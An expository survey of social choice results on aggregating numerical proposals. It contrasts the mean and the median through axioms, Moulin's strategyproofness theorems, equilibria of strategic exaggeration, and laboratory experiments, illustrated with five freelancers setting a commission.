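### Axioms that single out the mean

In 1930 Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently characterised a family that includes the mean. They considered rules defined for groups of every size that are anonymous, unanimous, continuous and strictly increasing in each proposal. They added a condition on subgroups: if each member of a subgroup replaces their proposal with the outcome that the rule gives for the subgroup alone, the overall outcome stays the same. The rules that meet all these conditions are the quasi-arithmetic means,

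f(v₁, …, vₙ) = φ⁻¹((φ(v₁) + … + φ(vₙ))/n),

where φ is continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing. Averaging logarithms is one example. If a change of zero or unit must not matter either, only the ordinary mean is left.

The subgroup condition requires the overall result to stay the same when every member of a subgroup adopts that subgroup's result. The mean meets this condition. For example, the freelancers at 10, 12 and 14 have a mean of 12, and the mean of 12, 12, 12, 24 and 40 is still 20. The median fails it, because the members at 10, 12 and 40 have a median of 12, and if all three adopt that value, the overall median drops from 14 to 12. The condition matters to a federation whose branches report only a headcount and a branch result, but a single committee has little reason to require it.

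Elkind, Greger and colleagues show that when a budget is divided among three or more items, the mean is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, independence (an item's share depends only on what members propose for that item) and score-unanimity (if everyone proposes the same share for an item, the item gets that share). To see why, suppose a group divides its money between rent, equipment and training, and every member moves their equipment money to rent. Independence keeps training's share unchanged, and score-unanimity gives equipment nothing, so rent must receive what rent and equipment received together before. The rule therefore has to be additive, and anonymity gives every member the same weight. The paper also shows that with four or more items, continuity can replace independence if the rule combines the proposals for each item separately and then rescales the results to add up to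 the whole budget.

Neither theorem helps the freelancers choose a rule, because they are setting a single percentage. This is like a budget with two items, where one share determines the other, so independence holds automatically. The median and the mid-range then meet all three axioms as well.

Michael Intriligator proposed a characterisation of the mean for combining probability distributions in 1973. It used an axiom about sensitivity to changes in probability that Elkind, Greger and colleagues call "rather esoteric". According to Suksompong and Teh, Rice corrected the result in 1977.

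### Axioms that single out the median

Brady and Chambers (2015), in *Spatial implementation*, characterise the geometric median, the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the proposals. On a single scale this is the ordinary median. They assume that members prefer nearer points and allow a rule to return several outcomes. The geometric median meets their axioms, and any other rule that meets them returns all of its outcomes and possibly more.

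When an odd number of members choose a single number, a direct argument rules out every rule except the median. It assumes anonymity, equal treatment of high and low around every point, and a stronger form of reinforcement monotonicity that Dietrich and List call approach monotonicity: the outcome must not change when a member moves closer to it, even if they stop short. Suppose a rule with these properties gave the freelancers 24 instead of 14. If the members at 10, 12 and 14 all move to 20 and the member at 40 moves to 24, everyone who moved is now closer to 24, so the outcome is still 24. The list now has three members at 20 and two at 24. Reflecting it around 22 gives a second list, with two members at 20 and three at 24, for which the outcome must be 20. But moving one member from 20 to 24 in the first list also gives the second list and must leave the outcome at 24, so the rule would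 need two different outcomes for the same list. The same steps exclude every other value except the median.

Reinforcement monotonicity would not be enough here, because a rule can satisfy it and still let members change the winner by moving closer to it. Choosing the most frequent proposal is such a rule. A member who switches to the winning proposal only adds to its lead. But with proposals of 10, 10, 24, 25 and 40, the winner is 10, and if the members at 25 and 40 both move closer to it by switching to 24, the winner becomes 24.

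### The rules compared

The table assumes an odd number of members. The last three rows are identical, so these nine axioms give no reason to prefer the mean to the mid-range. Of the two, only the mean satisfies the subgroup condition.

| Rule | Anonymity | Unanimity | Pareto efficiency | Continuity | Response monotonicity | Reinforcement monotonicity | Majoritarity | High and low alike | Independent of scale |
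|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Any increasing change |
| Other order statistics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Any increasing change |
| Other generalised medians | Yes | With a phantom at each end | With a phantom at each end | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | With symmetric phantoms | Only if the phantoms are converted too |
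| Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Zero and unit only |
| L_p for other finite p above 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Zero and unit only |
| Mid-range | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Zero and unit only |

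## Which rules give no member a reason to misreport?

Members who know the rule may do better by proposing something other than what they want. The mean of the freelancers' five proposals (10, 12, 14, 24 and 40 percent) is 20. If the member who wants 24 proposes 44 instead, the mean rises to 24 and that member gets exactly the commission they wanted. Under the median, none of the five can gain by misreporting.

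A rule is strategyproof if no member can get a better outcome by submitting anything other than their true peak. In symbols, if member i's peak is vᵢ, then i must like f(v₁, …, vᵢ, …, vₙ) at least as much as f(v₁, …, wᵢ, …, vₙ), for every alternative proposal wᵢ and whatever the others propose. Members therefore don't need to guess what the others will submit or whether they are honest.

### Why the median is strategyproof

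The freelancer at 40 cannot gain by misreporting. The other four proposals are 10, 12, 14 and 24, so the median of all five is 12 if the freelancer proposes less than 12, 14 if they propose more than 14, and their own proposal if it is in between. The closest they can get to 40 is 14, which they get by proposing 40. The member at 24 has the same options and also gets 14 by reporting honestly. The members at 10 and 12 can each move the median only within the range 14 to 24, and they get 14, the closest value to their own, by reporting honestly. The member at 14 already gets their preferred value.

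If a member proposes their peak and the median falls below it, they want to raise the median. Any other proposal above the median would leave it unchanged, and one below could only lower it, so misreporting can't help them. The same holds in reverse when the median is above their peak. The argument depends only on the order of the values, so it covers all single-peaked preferences.

Groups of members can't gain by colluding either. If everyone in a group wants a higher outcome, all their peaks are above the median. If they change their proposals one at a time, each member starts from a proposal above the current median, so no change can raise the median.

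A rule is uncompromising if, whenever a member proposes a value other than their peak, the outcome they would have got by proposing their peak lies between that peak and the new outcome. Kim Border and James Jordan named this property "uncompromisingness" in 1983. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* uses it as the definition of strategyproofness and explains why the two are equivalent for rules that use only the peaks. Suppose a member with a peak of 24 could move the outcome from 14 to 60 by misreporting. Some single-peaked preferences with a peak of 24 rank 60 above 14, so a member with those preferences would gain, and the rule cannot prevent this by treating them differently because it depends only on the peaks. Uncompromisingness also implies that raising a proposal never lowers the outcome and that the outcome never moves further than the proposal did.

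### Moulin's theorems

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules with this property, assuming that a rule uses only the members' peaks. An anonymous rule of this kind is strategyproof if and only if there are n + 1 fixed values α₀ ≤ α₁ ≤ … ≤ αₙ such that

f(v₁, …, vₙ) = median(v₁, …, vₙ, α₀, …, αₙ).

These fixed values are the phantoms, and they may lie at the ends of the scale. The total count of numbers, 2n + 1, is odd, so the median is unique.

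If the rule must also be Pareto efficient, it needs one phantom at each end of the scale, just as it does for unanimity. The other n − 1 phantoms can be placed freely.

A third theorem covers rules that need not treat members alike. It assigns a value a_S to every set S of members, including the empty set, and larger sets never have higher values than the smaller sets they contain. The outcome is

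f(v₁, …, vₙ) = min over all S of max(a_S and the proposals of the members in S).

The members of S can keep the outcome at or below a_S by all proposing a_S or less. With five members there are 32 such values, one for each subset S. Suppose the freelancer who proposes 40 percent owns three shares and the others own one each. Let a_S be 0 if the members of S hold at least four of the seven shares, and 100 otherwise. The commission is then the lowest rate x for which the members proposing x or less hold at least four shares, which is 24 percent. Dictatorship also fits the formula, with a_S equal to 0 when S contains the dictator and 100 otherwise.

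The assumption that a rule uses only peaks excludes some strategyproof rules. *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness* (Massó and Moreno de Barreda, 2011) gives the example of a majority vote between the two ends of the scale. No voter gains by voting for the end they like less, but a voter whose peak is in the middle could prefer either end, so the peaks do not determine the result. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) shows that a strategyproof rule depends only on peaks exactly when its possible outcomes form an interval of the scale. An efficient rule can produce every value, so Moulin's assumption excludes no efficient strategyproof rule.

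### Why the theorems hold

The proof starts by holding all proposals fixed except one member's. Let a be the outcome when that member proposes the bottom of the scale, and b the outcome when they propose the top. Raising a proposal never lowers the outcome, so every outcome the member can bring about lies between a and b.

Now suppose the member's peak v is between a and b, but an honest report gives an outcome below v. The member could instead propose the top of the scale and get b, which is at or above v. Some single-peaked preferences with peak v rank b above the honest outcome, so the rule would not be strategyproof. The same reasoning rules out an outcome above v, so the outcome must be v. If v is below a, the best outcome the member can get is a, by proposing the bottom of the scale, so an honest report must also give a. Likewise, if v is above b, an honest report must give b. The outcome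 is therefore always the median of v, a and b. For the freelancer at 40 under the ordinary median, a is 12 and b is 14.

The values a and b depend on what the other members propose. If one member always proposes the bottom of the scale, the rule is still strategyproof for the other n − 1 members, so the same argument applies to the next member. Weymark gives the full induction, which ends with lists in which every member proposes either the top or the bottom. Under an anonymous rule, only the number of members at the top matters, so there are n + 1 distinct cases, and each gives one phantom. The phantom αₖ is the outcome when k members propose the top and the rest propose the bottom.

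A group can use this to design its rule. The five freelancers could decide in advance what the commission should be if all of them wanted 0 percent, if one wanted 100 and the rest wanted 0, and so on up to all five wanting 100. As long as the commission they choose never falls as more of them want 100, these six answers determine the outcome for every other list of proposals.

### What different phantoms do

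Seven choices of phantoms give the freelancers these commissions:

| Rule | Six phantoms | Commission (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest proposal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 10 |
| Second-lowest proposal | 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 12 |
| Median | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100 | 14 |
| Highest proposal | 0, 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40 |
| Always 18 | 18, 18, 18, 18, 18, 18 | 18 |
| 18 unless all members want less or all want more | 0, 18, 18, 18, 18, 100 | 18 |
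| Uniform-phantom median | 0, 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 24 |

When k phantoms are at the top of the scale and the other n + 1 − k are at the bottom, the outcome is the k-th smallest proposal. Six phantoms at 18 keep the commission at 18 whatever the five members propose. With four at 18 and one at each end, the members can move the commission only if they all propose more than 18 or all propose less. The uniform-phantom median spaces its phantoms evenly from 0 to 100, so when members propose only 0 or 100, the outcome is the percentage who proposed 100.

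Moulin concluded that, when preferences are single-peaked, it makes little sense to object to the median or one of its variants. That is reasonable if a group puts strategyproofness first, but the variants can give very different results. The efficient rules in the table give the freelancers commissions from 10 to 40 percent, the whole range of their proposals. Strategyproofness rules out the mean but doesn't determine which of these rules should replace it.

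### Other descriptions of the same rules

Salvador Barberà, Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti described these rules in 1993 by listing which sets of members can keep the outcome at or below each value. *Single-peakedness and coalition-proofness* (Peleg and Sudhölter, 1999) gives the definition. For each value x, the rule specifies which sets of members win at x. A winning set still wins if members are added, a set that wins at x also wins at every higher value, and every set, including the empty set, wins at the top of the scale. The outcome is the lowest x at which the members proposing x or less form a winning set.

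A phantom in the interior of the scale marks a value at which the required number of supporters changes. Suppose the cooperative requires four supporters for any commission below 20 percent, but only three for 20 percent or more. Only three freelancers proposed less than 20, so the commission cannot go below 20, but those three are enough to keep it from going above 20. The same rule can be described by phantoms at 0, 0, 20, 100, 100 and 100.

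Ching (1998), in *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"*, assumed continuity instead of assuming that a rule uses only peaks, and derived the same family. Ching also expressed the non-anonymous rules as medians of the n proposals and n + 1 of the 2ⁿ values a_S, chosen according to the order of the members' proposals. In the example with seven shares, the relevant sets are the empty set, the member with the lowest proposal, the two members with the lowest proposals, and so on. Their values are 100, 100, 100, 100, 0 and 0. The median of these and the five proposals is 24, as before.

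Moulin proved the median and min-max theorems separately, but Weymark derives the median theorem from the min-max theorem. Under anonymity, a_S can depend only on the number of members in S, so the 32 values for five members reduce to six, and the min-max formula then gives the same number as the median formula. Weymark also shows that the theorems hold on any scale with at least two values. If the cooperative allows only multiples of five, and members propose and rank only those, the theorems still hold, but the phantoms must also be multiples of five.

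The newest description, in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, is the grading curve. It is a function g that never decreases and assigns a value on the scale to each share of the membership. The outcome is the highest value y for which

g(share of members proposing y or more) ≥ y.

The curve and the phantoms are linked by g(k/n) = αₖ. For the uniform-phantom median, the curve is a straight line, so on a scale from 0 to 100, a share of 40 percent has the value 40. Two of the five freelancers, or 40 percent, proposed 24 or more, and 40 is at least 24, so 24 passes. Only one, or 20 percent, proposed more than 24. Since 20 is below 24, no higher value passes, and the outcome is 24. For the ordinary median, the curve jumps from 0 to 100 at one half.

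The curve is most useful when membership changes. If the cooperative grew to 501 members and still added only four phantoms at 18, those phantoms would almost never affect the outcome. A fixed curve determines how many phantoms to add and where. The same work shows that an anonymous strategyproof rule uses one curve for groups of every size exactly when it is consistent, meaning that if two separate groups reach the same outcome, they also reach it when they vote together.

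### Why this does not contradict Gibbard and Satterthwaite

By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if members may hold any preferences, a rule with at least three possible outcomes is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. Moulin's rules can be strategyproof without being dictatorships because members are assumed to have single-peaked preferences.

Without that restriction, the median can also give a member a reason to misreport. Suppose the other four members propose 10, 10, 20 and 20. If the member who ranked the rates 40, 10, 20 honestly proposes 40, the median is 20. Proposing 10 instead lowers the median to 10, which this member prefers.

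When the number of members is even, the result also needs a suitable tie rule. If four freelancers propose commissions of 10, 12, 24 and 40 and the group takes the midpoint of the middle two, the commission is 18. The member who prefers 24 can then propose 36 instead and move the midpoint to 24. Always taking the lower middle proposal is strategyproof, and so is adding a fixed phantom. Black let one member break ties. If that member's proposal counts twice, the rule is still strategyproof but no longer anonymous.

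Finally, members must care only about the outcome. A freelancer who wants clients or colleagues to see them demanding a low commission, or who hopes to influence next year's vote, may write 0 regardless of what they want. The median does little to discourage this, since a freelancer at 10 can write anything from 0 to 14 without changing the result. Strategyproofness ensures that lying never brings a better outcome, but lying need not bring a worse one. A group therefore cannot fully rely on the proposals to learn how far apart its members are.

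### When members simply prefer nearer values

Many authors assume that members always prefer the nearer of two values. This assumption allows fewer possible preferences, so every rule that was strategyproof remains so, and other rules may become strategyproof. Massó and Moreno de Barreda identify all the additional rules. Each is a generalised median with jumps, meaning that the outcome skips certain intervals of the scale.

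Suppose the cooperative's payment provider can't handle rates between 10 and 30 percent. Members can still propose any rate, but if the median falls in the gap, the group moves it to the nearer edge. The freelancers' median of 14 becomes 10. If the member at 14 prefers whichever rate is closer, they have no reason to misreport, because 10 is four points away and 30 is sixteen. But if their preferences are only assumed to be single-peaked, they might prefer 30 to 10. They could then propose 24, which would make the median 24 and the commission 30.

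The switch from one edge of the gap to the other must come at the midpoint, which is 20 here. If the group moved every median above 13 up to 30, the member at 14 would write 12 to get 10. The group also needs a fixed convention for a median of exactly 20, such as always moving it down. Phantoms must not lie inside a gap.

These additions matter only when some values are unavailable. If all five freelancers wanted 20 percent, the rule would still give them 10 or 30, so it is not efficient on the full scale. Massó and Moreno de Barreda show that if a group requires such efficiency, the anonymous strategyproof rules are again the medians with n − 1 phantoms. Assuming that members prefer nearer values therefore does not make the mean strategyproof.

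### When preferences may not be single-peaked

If a few members may have unusual preferences, every generalised median except a constant one is open to manipulation, but not all to the same degree. Arribillaga and Massó (2016), in *Comparing generalized median voter schemes according to their manipulability*, compare rules by the set of preferences with which each member could ever gain by misreporting. One rule is at least as manipulable as another if, for every member, its set contains the other rule's set.

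They prove that only four phantoms matter when comparing how manipulable two rules are: the lowest, the second-lowest, the second-highest and the highest. Among non-constant rules, B is at least as manipulable as A exactly when B's interval from the lowest phantom to the highest contains A's, and its interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest also contains A's.

For five members, the outer interval of both the median and the uniform-phantom median runs from 0 to 100. The inner interval is also 0 to 100 for the median but only 20 to 80 for the uniform-phantom median, so the median is more manipulable. A member who proposes 50 under the uniform-phantom median knows that the outcome will be between 20 and 80. An odd preference for 5 over 10 then doesn't matter, provided they like both less than 20. Under the median, any such preference could matter, because the outcome could be anything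 from 0 to 100.

By this measure, the ordinary median is at least as manipulable as any other generalised median. Choosing the lowest or highest proposal is less manipulable, but it lets a single member set the outcome. If members may hold any preferences, a rule with interior phantoms can choose a phantom's value even when every member would prefer the same alternative, and only the order statistics remain efficient. The comparison also counts a preference that almost nobody holds the same as a common one, so a group whose members nearly all have single-peaked preferences has little reason to give up the median because of it.

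### Proposing a range

Sometimes a group has to choose an interval, such as the lowest and highest commission the cooperative may charge. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026) extends Moulin's theorems to this case. Each member proposes an interval, and prefers one interval to another if each end of the first lies between the corresponding ends of the second and of the member's own proposal.

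The anonymous strategyproof rules that use only the proposed intervals are again generalised medians, with n + 1 fixed intervals as phantoms. Each rule takes the median of all the lower ends, proposed and phantom, and does the same for the upper ends. If five freelancers propose 5–15, 10–20, 10–30, 20–25 and 30–50 percent, the ordinary median gives 10–25, which none of them proposed.

Efficiency is much more restrictive for a range than for a single number. The ordinary median is the only anonymous strategyproof rule that is also efficient when the number of members is odd, and no such rule exists when it is even. For example, suppose two members want the full range from 0 to 100 and two want exactly 50. A tie rule that takes the lower middle value at each end gives 0–50, but all four members could prefer 50–100. The first two would prefer it if they care more about the upper end, and the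 other two would if they mind low rates more than high ones. Groups can also collude under the ordinary median, which they cannot do when choosing one number. Only rules that fix one end of the range in advance, or respond to a single member, prevent this.

### Why the mean and the other L_p rules fail

As Dietrich and List noted, a strategyproof rule must satisfy reinforcement monotonicity: if a member switches their proposal to the current outcome, the outcome must not change. Suppose the outcome is x, and it moves to y when one member switches their proposal to x. Then a member whose true peak is x would get y by reporting honestly and x by submitting the old proposal. Every L_p rule with p above 1 fails this axiom, so none is strategyproof. Under the mean, for example, a freelancer who wants 20 percent while the others propose 12, 14, 24 and 40 gets 22 by proposing 20, but gets 20 by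 proposing 10.

Moulin's theorem gives a second reason. A generalised median returns either a member's proposal or one of a fixed, finite set of phantoms. As one member gradually raises their proposal, the mean passes through a continuous range of values that nobody proposed, and no finite set of phantoms can include them all.

For the freelancer at 24, the table gives the false proposal that would make the commission exactly 24 while the others stay honest:

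| p | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission if all are honest (percent) | 14 | 17.9 | 20 | 22.2 | 25 |
| Proposal that yields 24 | None | 64.6 | 44 | 37.6 | 8 |

Under the mid-range, this member has to report a value below everyone else's, because the outcome under honest reporting is slightly too high for them. As p falls towards 1, the exaggeration needed grows without limit. At p = 1.1 the member would have to report more than 10,000 percent, so on a scale that ends at 100 they could move the outcome only part of the way to their preferred value. Setting p just above 1 therefore limits what a misreport can achieve but does not remove the incentive.

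Trimming does not remove the incentive to misreport either. The Olympic mean of the honest proposals is 16.7 percent, and the member who prefers 24 percent can raise it to 22 percent by proposing 40.

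## What happens under the mean when members exaggerate?

The freelancer who wants 24 percent can raise the mean from 20 to 24 by proposing 44 if the other four are honest. But the others can exaggerate too, and each false proposal changes what the rest should propose. To judge the mean, a group needs to know what result these adjustments eventually lead to.

### Best replies and equilibrium

Let T be the sum of the other members' reports. A member with peak vᵢ gets exactly vᵢ by reporting the number s for which (T + s)/n = vᵢ, which is

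s = n·vᵢ − T.

On a scale from 0 to 100, a member's best report is 0 if s is negative and 100 if s is above 100. Renault and Trannoy (2011), in *Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation*, start from a version of this formula that lets members have different weights.

Suppose the freelancers begin with honest reports and revise them one at a time, from the lowest peak to the highest. The member at 10 would have to report −40 to bring the commission down to 10, so they report 0, and so does the member at 12. The member at 14 can now get exactly 14 by reporting 6. The member at 24 then reports 74, which raises the commission to 24, and the member at 40 reports 100, which raises it to 36. In the second round, the member at 14 drops to 0 and the member at 24 drops to 20. The reports are now 0, 0, 0, 20 and 100, and the commission is 24.

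At this point nobody can get a better outcome by changing only their own report, so the reports are a Nash equilibrium. Members who want less than 24 report 0, those who want more report 100, and only the member who wants exactly 24 reports something in between. The three members who wanted 14 or less would have preferred 20, the mean of the honest reports.

Renault and Trannoy point to a French tax that works like a weighted mean. Firms pay a training tax and choose which schools and universities receive it, so each firm's division of its payment acts as a vote. Firms may support as many institutions as they like, but most, especially small ones, typically give everything to one. The theory predicts this, but the lighter paperwork of a single payment could also explain it.

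### Why the result is a median

In any equilibrium under the mean, the outcome is the median of the n members' true peaks and n − 1 phantoms, which lie at 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n of the range. With five members and a scale from 0 to 100, the phantoms are 20, 40, 60 and 80. If the peaks are 10, 12, 14, 24 and 40, the combined values in order are 10, 12, 14, 20, 24, 40, 40, 60 and 80, so the outcome is 24.

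To prove this, let y be the equilibrium outcome. A member whose peak is below y must be reporting 0, since otherwise they could lower their report slightly and bring the outcome closer to their peak. For the same reason, a member whose peak is above y must be reporting 100. If a members have peaks above y, and b members have peaks at y or above, then

100a/n ≤ y ≤ 100b/n.

The left-hand inequality implies that the phantoms 100/n, 200/n, …, 100a/n are not above y, so at most n − 1 − a phantoms are above it. Adding the a peaks above y gives at most n − 1 numbers above it. The right-hand inequality implies that at most b − 1 phantoms are below y, and adding the n − b peaks below y gives at most n − 1 numbers below it. There are 2n − 1 numbers in total, so y is the median.

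This is the uniform-phantom median, one of Moulin's strategyproof rules. When members exaggerate under the mean, they therefore get the same outcome as if they had reported honestly under this median. Renault and Trannoy add that no group of members can gain by changing their reports together either.

With unequal weights, the phantoms depend on which member prefers which value. Suppose again that the freelancer who prefers 40 percent owns three of the seven shares and the other four members own one each. If everyone reports honestly, the weighted mean is 25.7 percent. In equilibrium, the other four report 0 and the freelancer reports 93.3, which makes the weighted mean exactly 40.

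### Which other rules behave this way

Yamamura and Kawasaki showed that strategic play leads to a generalised median under a wide class of rules. Yamamura (2008), in *An "Invisible Hand" in Votes*, gives the conditions. Members have single-peaked preferences over a closed interval, and the rule uses only their reported peaks. It treats members alike, can produce every value on the scale and responds continuously to each report. Finally, raising any report always raises the outcome. The outcome of every Nash equilibrium is then

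median(v₁, …, vₙ, f₁, …, fₙ₋₁),

where v₁, …, vₙ are the true peaks and fₖ is the outcome when k members report the top of the scale and the rest report the bottom. The proof for the mean carries over with fₖ in place of 100k/n.

Yamamura compares this to an invisible hand, because self-interested reports produce an efficient outcome that treats members alike. The drawback is that the outcome is always that of a generalised median, so no rule in this class will give strategic members the mean of their true peaks. *On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness* (Yamamura, 2011) extends the point to procedures in which members submit something other than a peak. If a member who can bring about two outcomes can always bring about every outcome between them, then any outcome that no group of members can jointly improve on is the outcome of a generalised median, possibly one that treats members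 differently.

The condition that a higher report always raises the outcome rightly excludes the median, which can have bad equilibria. If all five freelancers report 90 percent, the median is 90 and no single member can change it, so this is also a Nash equilibrium, although everybody would prefer 40. The mean has no such equilibria. Yamamura also cites joint work with Kawasaki showing that members who keep making best replies always end up at an equilibrium under the mean, as the freelancers did after two rounds, but not under medians. Yamamura therefore suggests that a group worried about bad equilibria might prefer a rule such as the mean, even though it rewards misreporting.

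The L_p rules with finite p above 1 meet all the conditions. The earlier formula for two opposing blocks gives their phantoms:

| p | Phantoms for five members | Commission if all are honest | Commission in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.9, 30.8, 69.2, 94.1 | 17.9 | 24 |
| 2 | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 20 | 24 |
| 3 | 33.3, 44.9, 55.1, 66.7 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 38.6, 46.6, 53.4, 61.4 | 23.3 | 38.6 |
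| 10 | 46.2, 48.9, 51.1, 53.8 | 24.8 | 40 |
| ∞ | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 25 | 40 |

As p falls towards 1, the phantoms move to the ends of the scale and the outcome approaches the ordinary median. As p grows, they all move to the middle. The mid-range fails the last condition, but the result still holds for equilibria that no group can jointly improve on. The mid-range's phantoms are all at 50, so the outcome is 50 unless every member wants less or every member wants more, in which case it is the peak nearest to 50. All five freelancers want less than 50, so the outcome is their highest peak, 40. A group that chose the mid-range as a compromise between its extreme members would get an outcome that depends mainly on where the scale begins and ends.

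Trimming does not prevent exaggeration either. Louis and colleagues show that unless a group trims all the way to the median, its members still report 0 or 100, apart from any who get exactly what they want. For five members, the Olympic mean has phantoms at 0, 33.3, 66.7 and 100. The freelancers' commission is again 24 in equilibrium, whereas it would be 16.7 if everyone reported honestly. In general, more trimming moves the equilibrium outcome closer to the median member's peak or leaves it unchanged.

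Trimming works against a lone extreme report, so it matters how often members exaggerate. According to Louis and colleagues, Lior and Hurley's *Combining expert judgment* (2002) compared degrees of trimming in computer simulations where members vote strategically with some probability, instead of assuming that everyone plays an equilibrium strategy.

### How far exaggeration moves the outcome

In the cooperative, exaggeration moves the outcome by only four points. Renault and Trannoy worked out how large the shift can be in a large group. Put the scale from 0 to 1 and let H(x) be the share of members, counted by weight, who want more than x. In equilibrium these members report 1 and the others report 0, so the outcome y satisfies H(y) = y. The average of the true peaks, μ, equals the area under H. Since H never increases, it is at least y everywhere up to y, so the area is at least y². H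 is also at most 1 up to y and at most y beyond it, so the area is at most y + y(1 − y). Solving both inequalities for y gives

1 − √(1 − μ) ≤ y ≤ √μ.

If the average peak is 1/2, the outcome must lie between 0.29 and 0.71. It reaches the upper limit when about 71 percent of the members want 0.71 and the rest want 0. By contrast, the median can be anywhere from 0 to 1 when the average peak is 1/2.

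The comparison is less clear when the average is near one end of the scale. With an average of 0.2, exaggeration can raise the outcome by 0.25 but lower it by only 0.09. This is the case in the cooperative, where the freelancer who wants 10 percent can lower their report by only 10 points, while the one who wants 40 can raise theirs by 60. The range of possible outcomes under the mean falls entirely within the range under the median only when the average lies between 1/4 and 3/4.

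These limits help a group that knows little about its members' views. But for a particular distribution, the median can come closer to the true average than the result of strategic voting under the mean. In Renault and Trannoy's example, 60 percent of the members have peaks spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and the other 40 percent have peaks at 0.4. The average peak is 0.28 and the median is about 0.33, but strategic voting under the mean gives 0.4.

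Bailey and Tovey (2025), in *The Price of Anarchy in Spatial Social Choice*, measure the damage using the quantity that a rule minimises, calculated from the true peaks. They divide its value at the equilibrium outcome by its value at the honest outcome. The price of anarchy is the largest ratio that any set of peaks can produce. When the scale is bounded, the price of anarchy for the mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances, lies between n and 2n.

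The ratio can reach n. Suppose four members want 0 and one wants 20. If all five report honestly, the mean is 4 and the sum of squared distances is 4 × 16 + 256 = 320. If the fifth member reports 100 instead, the mean rises to 20 and the sum to 4 × 400 = 1,600, five times as much. The freelancers are far from this worst case, since their sum rises by only 13 percent, from 616 at 20 percent to 696 at 24 percent.

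For the median, the price of anarchy measured by total distance is 1, so strategic reports never raise that total. This also holds when an even number of members use the midpoint of the two middle proposals, although that rule is not strategyproof. In the earlier four-member example, the freelancer at 24 moved the midpoint from 18 to 24, and the total distance stayed the same. For this result, Bailey and Tovey assume that nobody lies more than they need to, which excludes equilibria such as the one in which all five freelancers report 90. They also assume that the possible outcomes form a line or a box. When members choose two numbers together from certain triangular regions, the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large for the mean, and also for the median if the number of members is even.

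### What people do in the laboratory

Louis and colleagues tested the theory with 135 students at the University of Cyprus. Groups of five chose a whole number from 1 to 100, and each participant earned more the closer the result was to a target assigned to them. A third of the participants used the mean, a third the Olympic mean and a third the median, and nearly all played 80 rounds. Under the mean and the Olympic mean, most reports were at one end of the scale or the other. Under the mean, the outcome was on average 4.6 points from the equilibrium prediction and 8.5 points from the result of honest reporting. Under the Olympic mean, the distances were 6.3 and 9.4 points. When the researchers combined the two predictions to fit the outcomes, the equilibrium prediction got a weight of 77 percent and the honest one 23 percent.

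Under the median, the outcome was on average only 2.3 points from the median member's target. The published version, *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), adds that trimming raises the average payoff.

The experiment made strategic play easy, because participants knew everyone's target, watched the others' reports in real time and could revise their own for at least 20 seconds. Members of a committee that collects sealed proposals have much less to help them play strategically.

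In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, Puppe and Rollmann (2021) had 120 people in Karlsruhe divide 100 units of money among three projects, in groups of five. Half used the mean, and half used a normalised median, which takes the median for each project and rescales the results to add up to 100. Each group played with three sets of preferences. For each set, members played five rounds without knowing one another's preferences and three rounds knowing them.

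| | Mean | Normalised median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest reports (percent) | 6.2 | 19.0 |
| Reports matching the predicted equilibrium (percent) | 35.8 | 17.0 |
| Efficient outcomes, others' preferences unknown (percent) | 72.8 | 69.4 |
| Efficient outcomes, others' preferences known (percent) | 64.8 | 88.9 |
| Average payoff per round (points) | 33.3 | 39.3 |

Participants learned to exaggerate under the mean. When they did not know the others' preferences, honest reports fell from 21 percent in the first round to 2 percent in the fifth. Of all reports, 48.5 percent matched or came close to the predicted report, which usually put the whole budget on one project.

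The low honesty under the normalised median is more surprising. The rule is not strategyproof for three projects, but honesty was part of the predicted equilibrium in 18 of the 20 roles. About 60 percent of the reports were best replies to honest reports by the others, so many participants misreported in ways that would have made no difference to them. Some wrote afterwards that they had tried to irritate the others. When everyone knew the preferences, participants whose own report could decide the result were honest 42 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the rest.

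Puppe and Rollmann chose the preferences so that both rules had the same predicted outcome. The higher payoffs under the normalised median therefore came from what happened when people departed from the prediction. A likely reason is that every mistaken report moves the mean, whereas many leave a median unchanged. Puppe and Rollmann caution that the size of the advantage may not carry over to other preferences.

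Marchese and Montefiori (2011), in *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, had participants choose the quantity of a public good by taking the mean of their votes. Renault and Trannoy saw no strong misrepresentation in the results, with outcomes between those predicted for honest and for strategic voting. But Puppe and Rollmann consider the same results consistent with their own finding that people vote for extremes when the best strategy is easy to see. Both descriptions could be right if many participants exaggerated but some did so only partly or not at all.

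### Is exaggeration harmless if everyone does it?

Exaggeration under the mean may give some members an unfair advantage, because laboratory results suggest that members will not all exaggerate, or do it equally well. If they all exaggerated equally, the mean could be defended on the grounds that no one gains an unfair advantage. The theory gives this defence some support, since the equilibrium outcome is efficient and treats members alike.

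Suppose the freelancers at 10, 12 and 14 are honest and the other two make best replies. The member at 40 reports 100, the member at 24 reports 0 because the mean is already too high for them, and the commission is 27.2. If the members at 24 and 40 are honest instead and the other three make best replies, the commission is 14. The honest side loses each time, and the two results differ by more than three times as much as the honest mean and the full equilibrium do. A member who is the only honest one may lose nothing. If only the member at 10 is honest, the member at 24 offsets this by reporting 10 instead of 20, and the commission is still 24.

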